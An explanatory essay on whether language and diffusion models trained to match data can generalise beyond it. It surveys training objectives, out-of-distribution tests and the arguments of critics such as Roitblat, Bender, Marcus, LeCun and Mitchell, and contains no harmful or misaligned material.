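# Can a model trained to imitate data reason beyond that data?

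## What does a generative model learn from its data?

A generative model is a computer program that learns a probability distribution from examples and can produce new examples from it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on generative models of text, and image generators are generative models of pictures. Developers build these models mainly by fitting a large neural network to a very large collection of human-made data. Researchers have long disputed whether such a network can reason about matters its data do not cover. The answer depends on details of what the network learns and how it produces its output.

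*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general method. It assumes that the dataset was drawn from a data distribution that nobody can write down. The network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) determine a second distribution, the model distribution. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model distribution is from the data distribution. The model then generates new samples by drawing from the model distribution, and a good model is largely one whose samples have the same statistics as the data.

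### Predicting the next token

A language model applies this recipe to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chain rule of probability then splits the probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, into a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The equation is exact for any distribution over texts, so a model that gives next-token probabilities also assigns a probability to every possible text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next token in this way. After "So long and thanks for", its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

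The usual loss for this task is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occurred:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and log 4, about 1.39, if the model gave it probability 1/4. The amount added grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

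To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, runs the model again, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The network first gives every token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Dividing the scores by the temperature beforehand sharpens the distribution when the temperature is below 1 and flattens it when the temperature is above 1. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a vocabulary of only four tokens:

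| Token | Raw score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Always choosing the most likely token produces generic, repetitive text. Sampling at temperature 1 fairly often picks an odd token that spoils the sentence, because each odd token is unlikely but there are so many of them. Changing the temperature changes how often lower-ranked tokens appear, but not the ranking itself.

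### A model made of word pairs

The smallest useful language model looks one word back and gets its probabilities by counting. Suppose its entire training data are two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug". The word "the" occurs four times, and "cat", "mat", "dog" and "rug" each follow it once, so each gets a probability of 1/4. Every other word has a single continuation: "cat" and "dog" lead to "sat", "sat" leads to "on", "on" leads to "the", and "mat" and "rug" end the sentence. Starting from "the", the model therefore produces "the cat sat on the rug" with probability

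1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/16

That sentence was not in the data, but the model gives it the same probability as "the cat sat on the mat", which was. Both have a loss of about 0.46 per token if the end of the sentence counts as a token. The two training sentences make up 1/8 of the model's output, and the rest is new. Many of the new outputs are bad. The model produces just "the mat" a quarter of the time, and "the cat sat on the dog sat on the rug" once in 64 tries.

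"Imitation" can thus mean copying, recombining or applying a rule. A model copies when it reproduces a training sequence, such as "the cat sat on the mat". It recombines when it joins parts of different training sequences, as in "the cat sat on the rug". The word-pair model cannot apply a rule such as "the [animal] sat on the [object]". This rule would cover "the bird sat on the rug", given only that a bird is an animal, and would exclude "the mat" as a complete sentence. The word-pair model gives the bird sentence a probability of zero because it has no count for "bird".

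Recombination and rule-following can yield the same sentence, so the output alone is often not enough to tell them apart. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) distinguishes them by training models on patterns in which particular tokens tended to fill particular roles, then reversing those assignments in the test. The reversal should cause errors in a model that relies on statistics about individual tokens, but not in one that has learned the rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a fixed link between token and role, the models failed the reversed test. With a larger vocabulary they passed it, however strong the link had been in training. The variety of the data therefore affected whether a network acquired the rule.

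### How a transformer differs from a table of counts

Counting word sequences fails on real language because most possible sequences never occur, even in a large corpus. Jurafsky and Martin show this with the works of Shakespeare, which contain 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which have a count of zero. A model that predicts each word from the previous one produces near-nonsense, while one that uses the previous three produces fluent Shakespeare, but partly by copying. Only six continuations of "It cannot be" occur in the corpus, and the model's "It cannot be but so" comes straight from *King John*.

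A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, does not use such a table. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. What the network learns from sentences containing "hard" can therefore carry over to sentences containing "difficult". A stack of layers then combines the embeddings of the earlier tokens, using an operation called attention that sets how much each one contributes, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The network calculates probabilities from these scores, so it returns an answer even for a sequence that nobody has written before. It is also far too small to store all its training text word for word, though it has plenty of room to store some of it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on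 over 15 trillion tokens, about 37 for each parameter.

Many image generators work by diffusion. As *A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (2024) explains, training adds noise to real images step by step until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse these steps, so it can later turn fresh noise into a new image. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) points to experiments in which such models generated meaningful images distinct from their training data, after training on far fewer examples than existing theory suggested they would need.

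### Inside and outside the training distribution

Whether a model has gone beyond its data depends on what counts as the data. The training distribution is the probability distribution we assume the training examples were drawn from, and there is some choice in what to assume. If the cat and dog sentences came from a machine that prints one or the other at random, then "the cat sat on the rug" has zero probability in the training distribution, but if they are a small sample of simple English, it has some probability.

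The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not the phrase "ruby slippers". The phrase is in the support of English but not in the support of a model that counts word pairs in that corpus. An old fix is to add one to every count. If we add "bird" to the vocabulary of the cat-and-dog model and do this, "bird" follows "the" with probability 1/13, which is an improvement, but so does "on". Every unseen pair now has a count of one, whether or not it makes sense.

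Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a transformer can in principle produce any text. It is harder to determine whether the model gives sensible probabilities to text unlike anything in its training data, and a low training loss is not enough to show that it does.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. The term is not very informative unless one also specifies how the two distributions differ. Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal* differ in vocabulary, subject and style, and Jurafsky and Martin call statistical models "pretty useless as predictors" when the training and test text differ that much. Experimenters usually prefer to change one property at a time. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), for example, the training problems took fewer than 595 tokens to execute step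 by step, and the OOD problems took more. The paper also tested the models on unseen problems below the threshold to check that they had learned the task. Researchers call success on the longer problems length generalisation, and *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) treats it as a canonical example of OOD generalisation.

This kind of control is much harder with a model trained on a large part of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and starts with a small model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. Adding typos to the test stories therefore makes them OOD in a known respect, and the share of misspelled words determines how far they depart from the training data.

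Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates it with strings of letters. In one training example, the model receives APPL, replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet to get NCCY, and then moves the first letter to the end to get CCYN. A test on PALP, where the right answer is NYCC, is compositional because the letters are familiar and only their order is new. A test on APPY, where the right answer is CCLN, counts as out of distribution because no training input contained a Y. The word-pair model showed very modest compositional generalisation when it produced a sentence that put the cat on the rug. It could do so only because, in that tiny language, a good next word depends only on the word before it.

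### Learning and working inside the prompt

Examples can also affect a language model after training. If a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, the model will often handle a new case in the same way. Doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (its parameters), is called in-context learning. What the model picks up this way does not last beyond the conversation. How much the examples teach is unclear. Jurafsky and Martin cite findings that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, and conclude that the main benefit seems to come from showing the task and the format of the answer.

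A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. One problem in the textbook is to count the slices in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8. To answer immediately, the model has to give "48" a high probability from the question alone. If it first writes that 2 × 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16, both results become part of the context for the next prediction, and only an addition remains. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it can break a calculation into steps and use its own output as working memory. Jurafsky and Martin trace the method to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who put worked solutions into the prompt. Developers now train models to write such chains by default.

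### The stages of training

Jurafsky and Martin caution that there are limits to what one can expect from a model whose only training objective is to predict the next word. Developers therefore train a current model in several stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus, mostly text from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer it. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it came back with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Researchers also use the term foundation model for a large model that they train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.
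2. Many developers add a stage called mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, with extra mathematics, science and code, and gives its purpose as preparing the model for reinforcement learning.
3. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. The task is still next-token prediction with the cross-entropy loss, but only the tokens of the response count towards it.
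4. In preference alignment, people or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so.
5. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model's own sampled outputs when an automatic check finds them correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives matching a known mathematical answer and passing a program's tests as examples of such checks.

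A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through RLVR, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Pretraining, mid-training and instruction tuning all reward a model for matching existing text. RLVR instead gives the full reward to any solution that passes the check, even if it resembles nothing in the corpus. "Trained to imitate data" therefore accurately describes a base model, but it leaves out part of how developers make a reasoning model.

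## What does the argument claim, and who holds it?

Some researchers argue that a model of this kind cannot be generally intelligent, however large it becomes. Their case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train the model only to match its data.
2. Its outputs are therefore statistically similar to those data.
3. Nothing in its design is a separate mechanism for reasoning.
4. General intelligence needs reasoning that does not depend on similarity to past data.
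5. The model is therefore not generally intelligent, and scaling (adding parameters, data and computing power) will not make it so.

This argument combines objections from several critics, few of whom would accept all of it. Some object to what training optimises, some to the design of the network, and some mainly to the evidence people offer for machine intelligence. They also mean different things by general intelligence. In 1958, Herbert Simon's standard was the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds, while François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

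The first premise is true of a base model but not of one that has also been trained with RLVR. A critic can reply that RLVR only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Paraphrase as the default explanation

Herbert Roitblat, author of *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), comes closest to holding the whole argument. In *State of thought on GenAI* he writes that when models' output looks like reasoning, "the default hypothesis must be that they are paraphrasing the text" they learned from. He argues that engineers know they built these systems to fill in missing words, and he knows of no plausible theory of how this training would produce reasoning. He adds that law school admission tests and similar exams are on the web, so a model can pass them by paraphrasing, and that anyone who claims models do more than paraphrase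 needs extraordinary evidence.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, also argues that passing a test does not prove that a model reasons. "If the model reasons, it will pass the test; it passed; so it reasons" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the model could have passed in some other way. He applies this to ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Developers could in principle generate every grid that the puzzle-setters would allow, pay people to label the transformation in each, and train a model on the labels. The model would pass, but the labellers would have done the reasoning. The argument requires only that this be possible, though the scheme is hardly practical as described. A grid of 30 by 30 cells in 10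 colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible states, and Roitblat does not estimate how far the setters' constraints would reduce that number.

The charge is correct about deduction, but most scientific evidence is not deductive. A pass supports the reasoning hypothesis to the extent that a reasoner is more likely to pass than a paraphraser. Suppose a reasoner would pass a test with probability 0.9. If the answers are on the web, a paraphraser might also pass with probability 0.9, and the result favours neither hypothesis. If the questions are new and a paraphraser would pass with probability only 0.05, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by 18. Roitblat's complaint is therefore most damaging when test items or close variants of them are in the training data, which is called contamination. Outsiders often cannot check for this. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, describes the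 scientific dispute as one between reasoning and plagiarism, and finds it very hard to settle while the training data and the transcripts of people's conversations with the model remain opaque.

Roitblat also thinks observers give the machine credit for human work, which he calls anthropogenic debt. He lists seventeen things that people supply, among them the training data, the layers, the choice of problem and the prompt, and only one that the machine supplies, the adjustment of parameters. He cites a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use a model. The researchers had spent significant time developing the prompt for the model that worked alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat concludes that the trial measured the quality of the prompts. This is a fair criticism of the trial, but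 his list is less persuasive. Everything a network learns is in its parameters, so counting their adjustment as one item out of eighteen is a poor measure of how much that adjustment contributes.

Roitblat's most specific claim concerns insight problems, which can be solved only by finding a new way to represent them. One example asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a checkerboard that has lost two opposite corners and so has 62 squares. A program could try arrangements one by one (the full board has over 12 million). But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, and since every domino covers one of each, the task is impossible. Unlike a search of one board, this argument also applies to larger boards. Roitblat accepts that a model can report this solution, since people have written about it, but he says that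 models could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

In a later essay, *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat discusses what is inside the network. He compares language models with behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour through stimuli and responses alone. The context is the stimulus and the next token is the response, with "nothing in the model except for statistical summarizations" of how the two go together. He also describes the contents as tokens and mathematical functions of tokens. That is true but excludes very little, because a program that adds numbers or checks proofs also computes a mathematical function of tokens. His stronger claim is that a model must learn each association between context and token independently. This would be a severe limit, but it conflicts with how embeddings work, and he allows in the same essay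 that compression gives some generalisation to similar contexts.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine but without any reference to meaning. It is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, including their environmental impact, the viewpoints that dominate their data, and the ease with which synthetic text misleads people, and it does not set out a theory of generalisation.

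The argument is older than the phrase "stochastic parrots". In a 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to predict their messages. Bender (2026) still presents the thought experiment in lectures to argue that a learner with access only to linguistic form will learn only patterns in form. In her post *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), she explains the phrase as one attempt to make vivid what a language model does when used to produce text. She now also uses "synthetic text extruding machine".

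Her position has been steady, but readers have drawn different predictions from it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the criticism fails on some interpretations and holds on others, and that nobody defined it clearly. One commenter on the essay recalls that the octopus paper claimed no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". That claim was testable, and models now complete such sums easily. The same commenter quotes one of the parrot paper's authors, who explains "parroting" as a description of training, in which the model is rewarded for correctly predicting the next piece of text. On that reading, the term restates the first premise and leaves open what a network might learn in order to predict well.

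### Systematicity and variables

An older version of the objection concerns the design of neural networks in general. Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units, trained on examples, can model thought, and Rothschild treats today's language models as a demonstration of its power. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked it in 1988. They observed that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules, because the same parts and the same rule give both thoughts. They argued that a network doesn't need such structure, and that one could build a network that handles one sentence and fails on the other. They concluded that connectionism either merely describes the hardware on which a system of structured symbols runs or leaves systematicity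 unexplained. The argument shows that a network's design does not guarantee systematic behaviour, but it leaves open whether training can produce it.

In the same year, Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever made a related criticism of a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that learned English past tenses. According to Roitblat, the designers had coded the sounds of words in a way that already contained most of the solution. Lachter and Bever called such aids TRICS, "The Representation It Crucially Supposes". Roitblat suspects that language models benefit from TRICS that nobody has identified yet.

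Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, turned the objection into an experiment. He holds that networks lack operations over abstract variables, which are placeholders for anything of the right kind. The simplest such operation is "the output equals the input". In an experiment he described again in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. People who see those examples copy 1111 as 1111, but the network tended to give 1110. The output unit for the last digit had learned only to produce 0, and what the other units learned about copying did not affect it.

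In 2021, Marcus and Davis extended the criticism to foundation models in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* They cited Allyson Ettinger's finding that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". They listed seven things a general intelligence needs, including a running model of the world, the ability to reason about relations between entities, and compositionality (understanding wholes in terms of their parts).

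Marcus (2025) shifts the emphasis to scaling. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* argues that adding data and computing power has failed to produce general intelligence. Marcus cites Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that used 15 times the computing power of its predecessor and still invented facts, such as an earthquake in Montana. He expected that letting models compute for longer when answering would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. He also allows that scaling may be part of the solution, alongside new ideas. The failures he cites are now old. His claim about pure scaling is also difficult to test, because developers have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, and Marcus could count any resulting success as one of the new ideas he asked for.

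### Causes, abstract states and brittle heuristics

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning, raised this objection in a 2021 tweet, quoted by Marcus and Davis, that asked what scientific principle would allow foundation models to escape the theoretical limits of data-centric methods. Causal reasoning provides an exact example of such a limit. Suppose someone observes two switches that are always in the same position and are up half the time. Forcing the first switch up will always send the second up if the first controls the second, but if the second controls the first, the second will still be up only half the time. Both arrangements produce identical observations, so more observations of the same kind will never distinguish them. It is less clear how this limit applies to text, because a large corpus also contains reports of what happened when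 people intervened, for example by forcing a switch up.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objects to generative prediction itself. Before leaving the company in 2025, he said that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into a more abstract state, discarding detail, and makes its predictions there instead of trying to predict every word or pixel. A robot that used one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's objection is thus to the first premise, not to learning from data. His own proposal is also a deep network, which explains how he could ridicule Marcus in 2022 for writing that deep learning was hitting a wall.

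LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces text one token at a time. If each token has probability e of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. The second assumption fails when a model corrects a mistake in its chain of thought.

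In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) also doubts that learning from language alone is enough. He cites young children as evidence that intelligence involves much more than language, and he wants to combine language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of cognition.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has suggested that a model's skill may instead come from a large collection of brittle heuristics, each adequate for familiar cases. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how she and Martha Lewis tested a similar idea with letter puzzles. If abcd becomes abce, for example, then ijkl should become ijkm. The researchers then changed the alphabet, for instance by swapping b and u. In that alphabet b comes after t, so qrst should become qrsb. People did well on both kinds of puzzle, but every GPT model in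 the test did worse with the altered alphabets. These were models from early 2024, so the method matters more now than the scores.

Her position in 2026 is more about measurement. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate methods for assessing it. She proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. One cautionary example in the interview is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his questioners. This became clear when he failed with questioners who did not know the answer.

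*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that models go well beyond parroting through what it calls context-directed extrapolation, in which the prompt directs how the model extends what it learned in training. According to the paper, the resulting abilities are predictable and controllable, but they do not amount to advanced human-like reasoning, and more training will not extend them without limit.

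### What do "similar" and "disconnected from data" mean?

The second premise depends on what counts as similar. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, more than five million for every token in the training data of Llama 3.1, so nearly all sums of two such numbers are missing from any corpus. An answer to such a sum could resemble the data in wording, by repeating a sum that someone wrote down. It could resemble the data in structure, with the right format and a plausible number of digits, even if the digits are wrong. Or it could come from a process like the one that produced the data, which for sums is usually addition.

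The conclusion follows most clearly if similarity means similarity in wording, because a system that can only repeat wording cannot do a new sum. But the premise is then false even for the word-pair model of the cat and the dog, since seven-eighths of its output was not in its training data. If similarity means similarity in structure, the premise is plausible but the conclusion does not follow, because right and wrong answers to a new sum can be equally similar to old ones. If it means similarity in process, and the people who wrote the data were reasoning, then similarity to the data would count in favour of the model. *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) finds the same kind of problem in phrases such as "just autocomplete", which are partly true but also imply further claims that need separate support, such as that models cannot generalise to out-of-distribution data.

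The fourth premise requires reasoning that does not depend on past data, which also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading requires only that the reasoner did not copy the answer. People meet this standard every day, and whether models do is an empirical question. The strong reading requires reasoning independent of all experience, which no human achieves. Roitblat's own example does not meet this standard either. Einstein explained the photoelectric effect by proposing that light consists of particles, which contradicted the physics texts of his day, but as Roitblat notes, he already knew Max Planck's work on quantised oscillations.

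Roitblat wants something between the two, namely the ability to form a new representation that contradicts the existing texts. This standard is meaningful and compatible with experience, but it is extremely demanding. Most people never do anything comparable to what Einstein did, and most students learn the colouring argument from someone else. A critic who makes this standard a condition of general intelligence therefore has to say whether ordinary people meet it, perhaps through smaller insights, and then apply the same threshold to models.

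### What would count against each version?

A version of the argument makes a prediction if some possible observation would contradict it. The versions differ greatly in this respect:

| Version | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Roitblat on insight problems | A model solves an insight problem that had no known answer |
| Roitblat on intelligence as a property of mind | None in behaviour alone |
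| Bender, Gebru and colleagues on form without meaning | None in behaviour alone |
| The octopus paper on sums, as the LessWrong reader reports it | A model trained only on text prediction reliably completes "Three plus five equals" |
| Pearl's question | None, since it asks for an explanation |
| Marcus on variables | A network without built-in variables applies a rule to kinds of values that were absent from its training |
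| Marcus on pure scaling | More data and computing power alone produce a reliable general intelligence |
| LeCun on accumulating errors | Models often produce very long answers that are correct |
| Mitchell on brittle heuristics | Models do as well on altered versions of a task as on familiar ones |
| *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* | Reasoning ability keeps growing with training, with no sign of a limit |

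Some of these tests are hard to apply. When a mathematician and a model solve an open problem together, it may be unclear which of them had the insight. The paraphrase hypothesis would also lose its content if its defenders counted as paraphrase any output whose individual steps have some precedent. That definition would include a new proof made of familiar moves, and most human proofs as well. Roitblat writes that careful experiments could distinguish real mental properties from memorised language patterns, but in the same essay he says that it is impossible to prove that a system is or is not intelligent.

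### Understanding and consciousness

The versions of the argument that no behaviour could contradict are mostly about something other than performance, such as whether a model's words refer to anything or whether the model is conscious. These are serious philosophical questions, but answering them doesn't settle how the model will do on a new problem. A chess program can find strong moves in positions that nobody has played before, and spectators can verify this without deciding whether it is conscious. Similarly, Bender could be right that a language model has no access to meaning even if the model produced a correct and original proof.

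The word "understanding" causes more confusion, because some critics define it by performance. At a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Mitchell described the core of understanding as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", Science News reported. Under her definition, asking whether a model understands is very close to asking whether it generalises beyond its training distribution, which is different from Bender's question about meaning.

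How a system reaches its answers is a separate matter, but it does affect performance. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, whom Roitblat cites, imagined someone who holds a brilliant conversation in a language he does not know by reciting memorised replies. His words are as good as a fluent speaker's until the conversation moves beyond the replies he has memorised, and then he has nothing to say.

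## Does training a model to match data prevent it from learning a rule?

Roitblat argues that a language model has nothing to reason with because its developers trained it to fill in missing words. A transformer's design includes no component for reasoning, but it includes none for French grammar either, and a trained model has some French grammar in its parameters. Whether training could also put a rule for solving problems there depends on what lowers the loss.

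### What the loss determines

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training distribution and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected cross-entropy loss per text is the average of −log q(x), weighted by p(x), and it splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model is from the data distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every text in the support.

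Suppose "the cat sat on the" is followed by "mat" three-quarters of the time and "rug" the rest. The entropy of the next word is 0.56. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.69, and the extra 0.13 is the KL divergence. A model that gives "mat" 3/4 and "rug" 1/4 has an expected loss of 0.56, and no model can do better.

The formula contains only probabilities, so a lookup table and an algorithm that output the same probabilities have the same loss. Training a model to match data therefore does not rule out a mechanism for reasoning, and the third premise of the argument does not follow from the first. Training does not guarantee such a mechanism either, because the table would have the same loss wherever it had an entry.

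Texts outside the support have a weight of zero in both sums. A perfect model gives them no probability, since its probabilities for the texts in the support already add up to 1. But a user can type a prompt that no text in the support begins with. The model will continue it, and the expected loss is the same whatever the continuation is.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language. Every training string, such as "aaabbb", followed two rules: it had equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a came after a b. The researchers then gave a trained transformer prompts that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it would still balance the letters, here by adding "bb". It did so for 43.7% of the prompts, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. They also trained two more networks, one with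 an added signal that encouraged balancing and one with a signal that discouraged it. All three trained networks reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they balanced the letters.

Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since the loss could not have produced it. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data equally well. It can come from the network's design, the training algorithm, or the way the input is coded. Here it favoured the balancing rule to some extent, but not reliably.

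A web corpus is so varied that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but this makes little practical difference. If a kind of prompt begins one text in a trillion, and a model gives the right continuation a probability of 1/1000 when it should be 1, the expected loss per text rises by about 7 × 10⁻¹², far too small to measure. Reizinger and colleagues similarly prove that, for a simplified family of text distributions, a model can come arbitrarily close to the data distribution and still be unable to learn in context.

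### Rules that fit the same sums

Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the rule. Even if every token in Llama 3.1's training data had been a complete sum, the data would have included only about one in 5 × 10²⁶ of the 8.1 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers. A model that could only look up remembered sums would therefore get almost every new sum wrong.

The addition method that children learn at school needs very little memory. It works from right to left, and in each column it takes two digits and a carry and returns one digit and a new carry. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and a few hundred random sums will almost certainly include them all. The loss also favours the method over a table of memorised sums. If the model sees each sum only once, every batch is new, and storing old sums will hardly reduce the loss.

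But the school method is not the only short rule that fits. Another would add the last 20 columns, write down the final carry, and ignore any digits further to the left. On numbers of up to 20 digits, the two rules always agree:

| Rule | Sums in the training data | New sums of 20-digit numbers | Sums of 21-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the sum, or guess | Right | Nearly all wrong | Nearly all wrong |
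| Add the last 20 columns | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Add every column | Right | Right | Right |

More data of the same kind will eventually reveal the lookup table's errors, but it will never distinguish between the other two rules. If no training number has more than 20 digits, those two have exactly the same loss even on an infinite sample. A person would probably choose the rule that adds every column because it is simpler to state. That rule may not be simpler for a transformer, which has to use a code marking each token's position to match the digits in each column. If all the training sums are short, a longer sum will include some positions that the network was never trained on.

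*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* cites a 2024 paper in which Cho and colleagues achieved strong generalisation in arithmetic by building some of the task's structure into the codes the network uses to represent position. Lachter and Bever would have recognised this as help from the designers, which is a fair objection to giving the network all the credit. Still, changing how the network represents position was enough to improve the result, so the training objective was not the obstacle.

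### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

The equation above uses the training distribution, but developers have only a finite sample from it. If we replace p with the sample, giving each example equal probability, the model with the lowest possible loss is one that reproduces the sample. For the two sentences about the cat and the dog, this model would give each sentence a probability of 1/2, with a loss of about 0.12 per token, compared with 0.46 for the word-pair model. The word-pair model cannot reproduce the sample because it uses only the previous word, and all its new sentences, good and bad, result from that limitation.

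Image generators show this most clearly, because researchers can write down the perfect model. During training, a diffusion network receives an image y, which is a training image plus random noise of standard deviation σ. Its loss is the squared distance between its output and the clean image. The best possible output is an average of the training images x₁ to x_N, weighted by how likely each is to have produced y:

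D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

For example, a training set might contain two single-pixel images, one black (−1) and one white (+1). Given a noisy pixel of 0.2 and a σ of 1, the formula gives white a weight of 0.60 and black 0.40, so the output is a grey of about 0.2. If σ is 0.2, white gets a weight of more than 0.9999. Generation starts with a lot of noise and removes it gradually, so it begins with a blend of all the training images and ends with one of them. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback, because the closer the picture gets to a training image, the more strongly the formula pulls it there.

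A model that minimised its loss exactly on a finite training set would therefore only reproduce that set. More data would not help much in practice, because the number of examples such a model needs to avoid memorising grows exponentially with the dimension of the data (for a picture, the number of pixel values), according to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026). Real diffusion models sometimes produce near-copies of their training images, but mostly produce new ones. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that their generalisation is "a phenomenon of implicit bias", meaning that it comes from the network and its training rather than from the objective.

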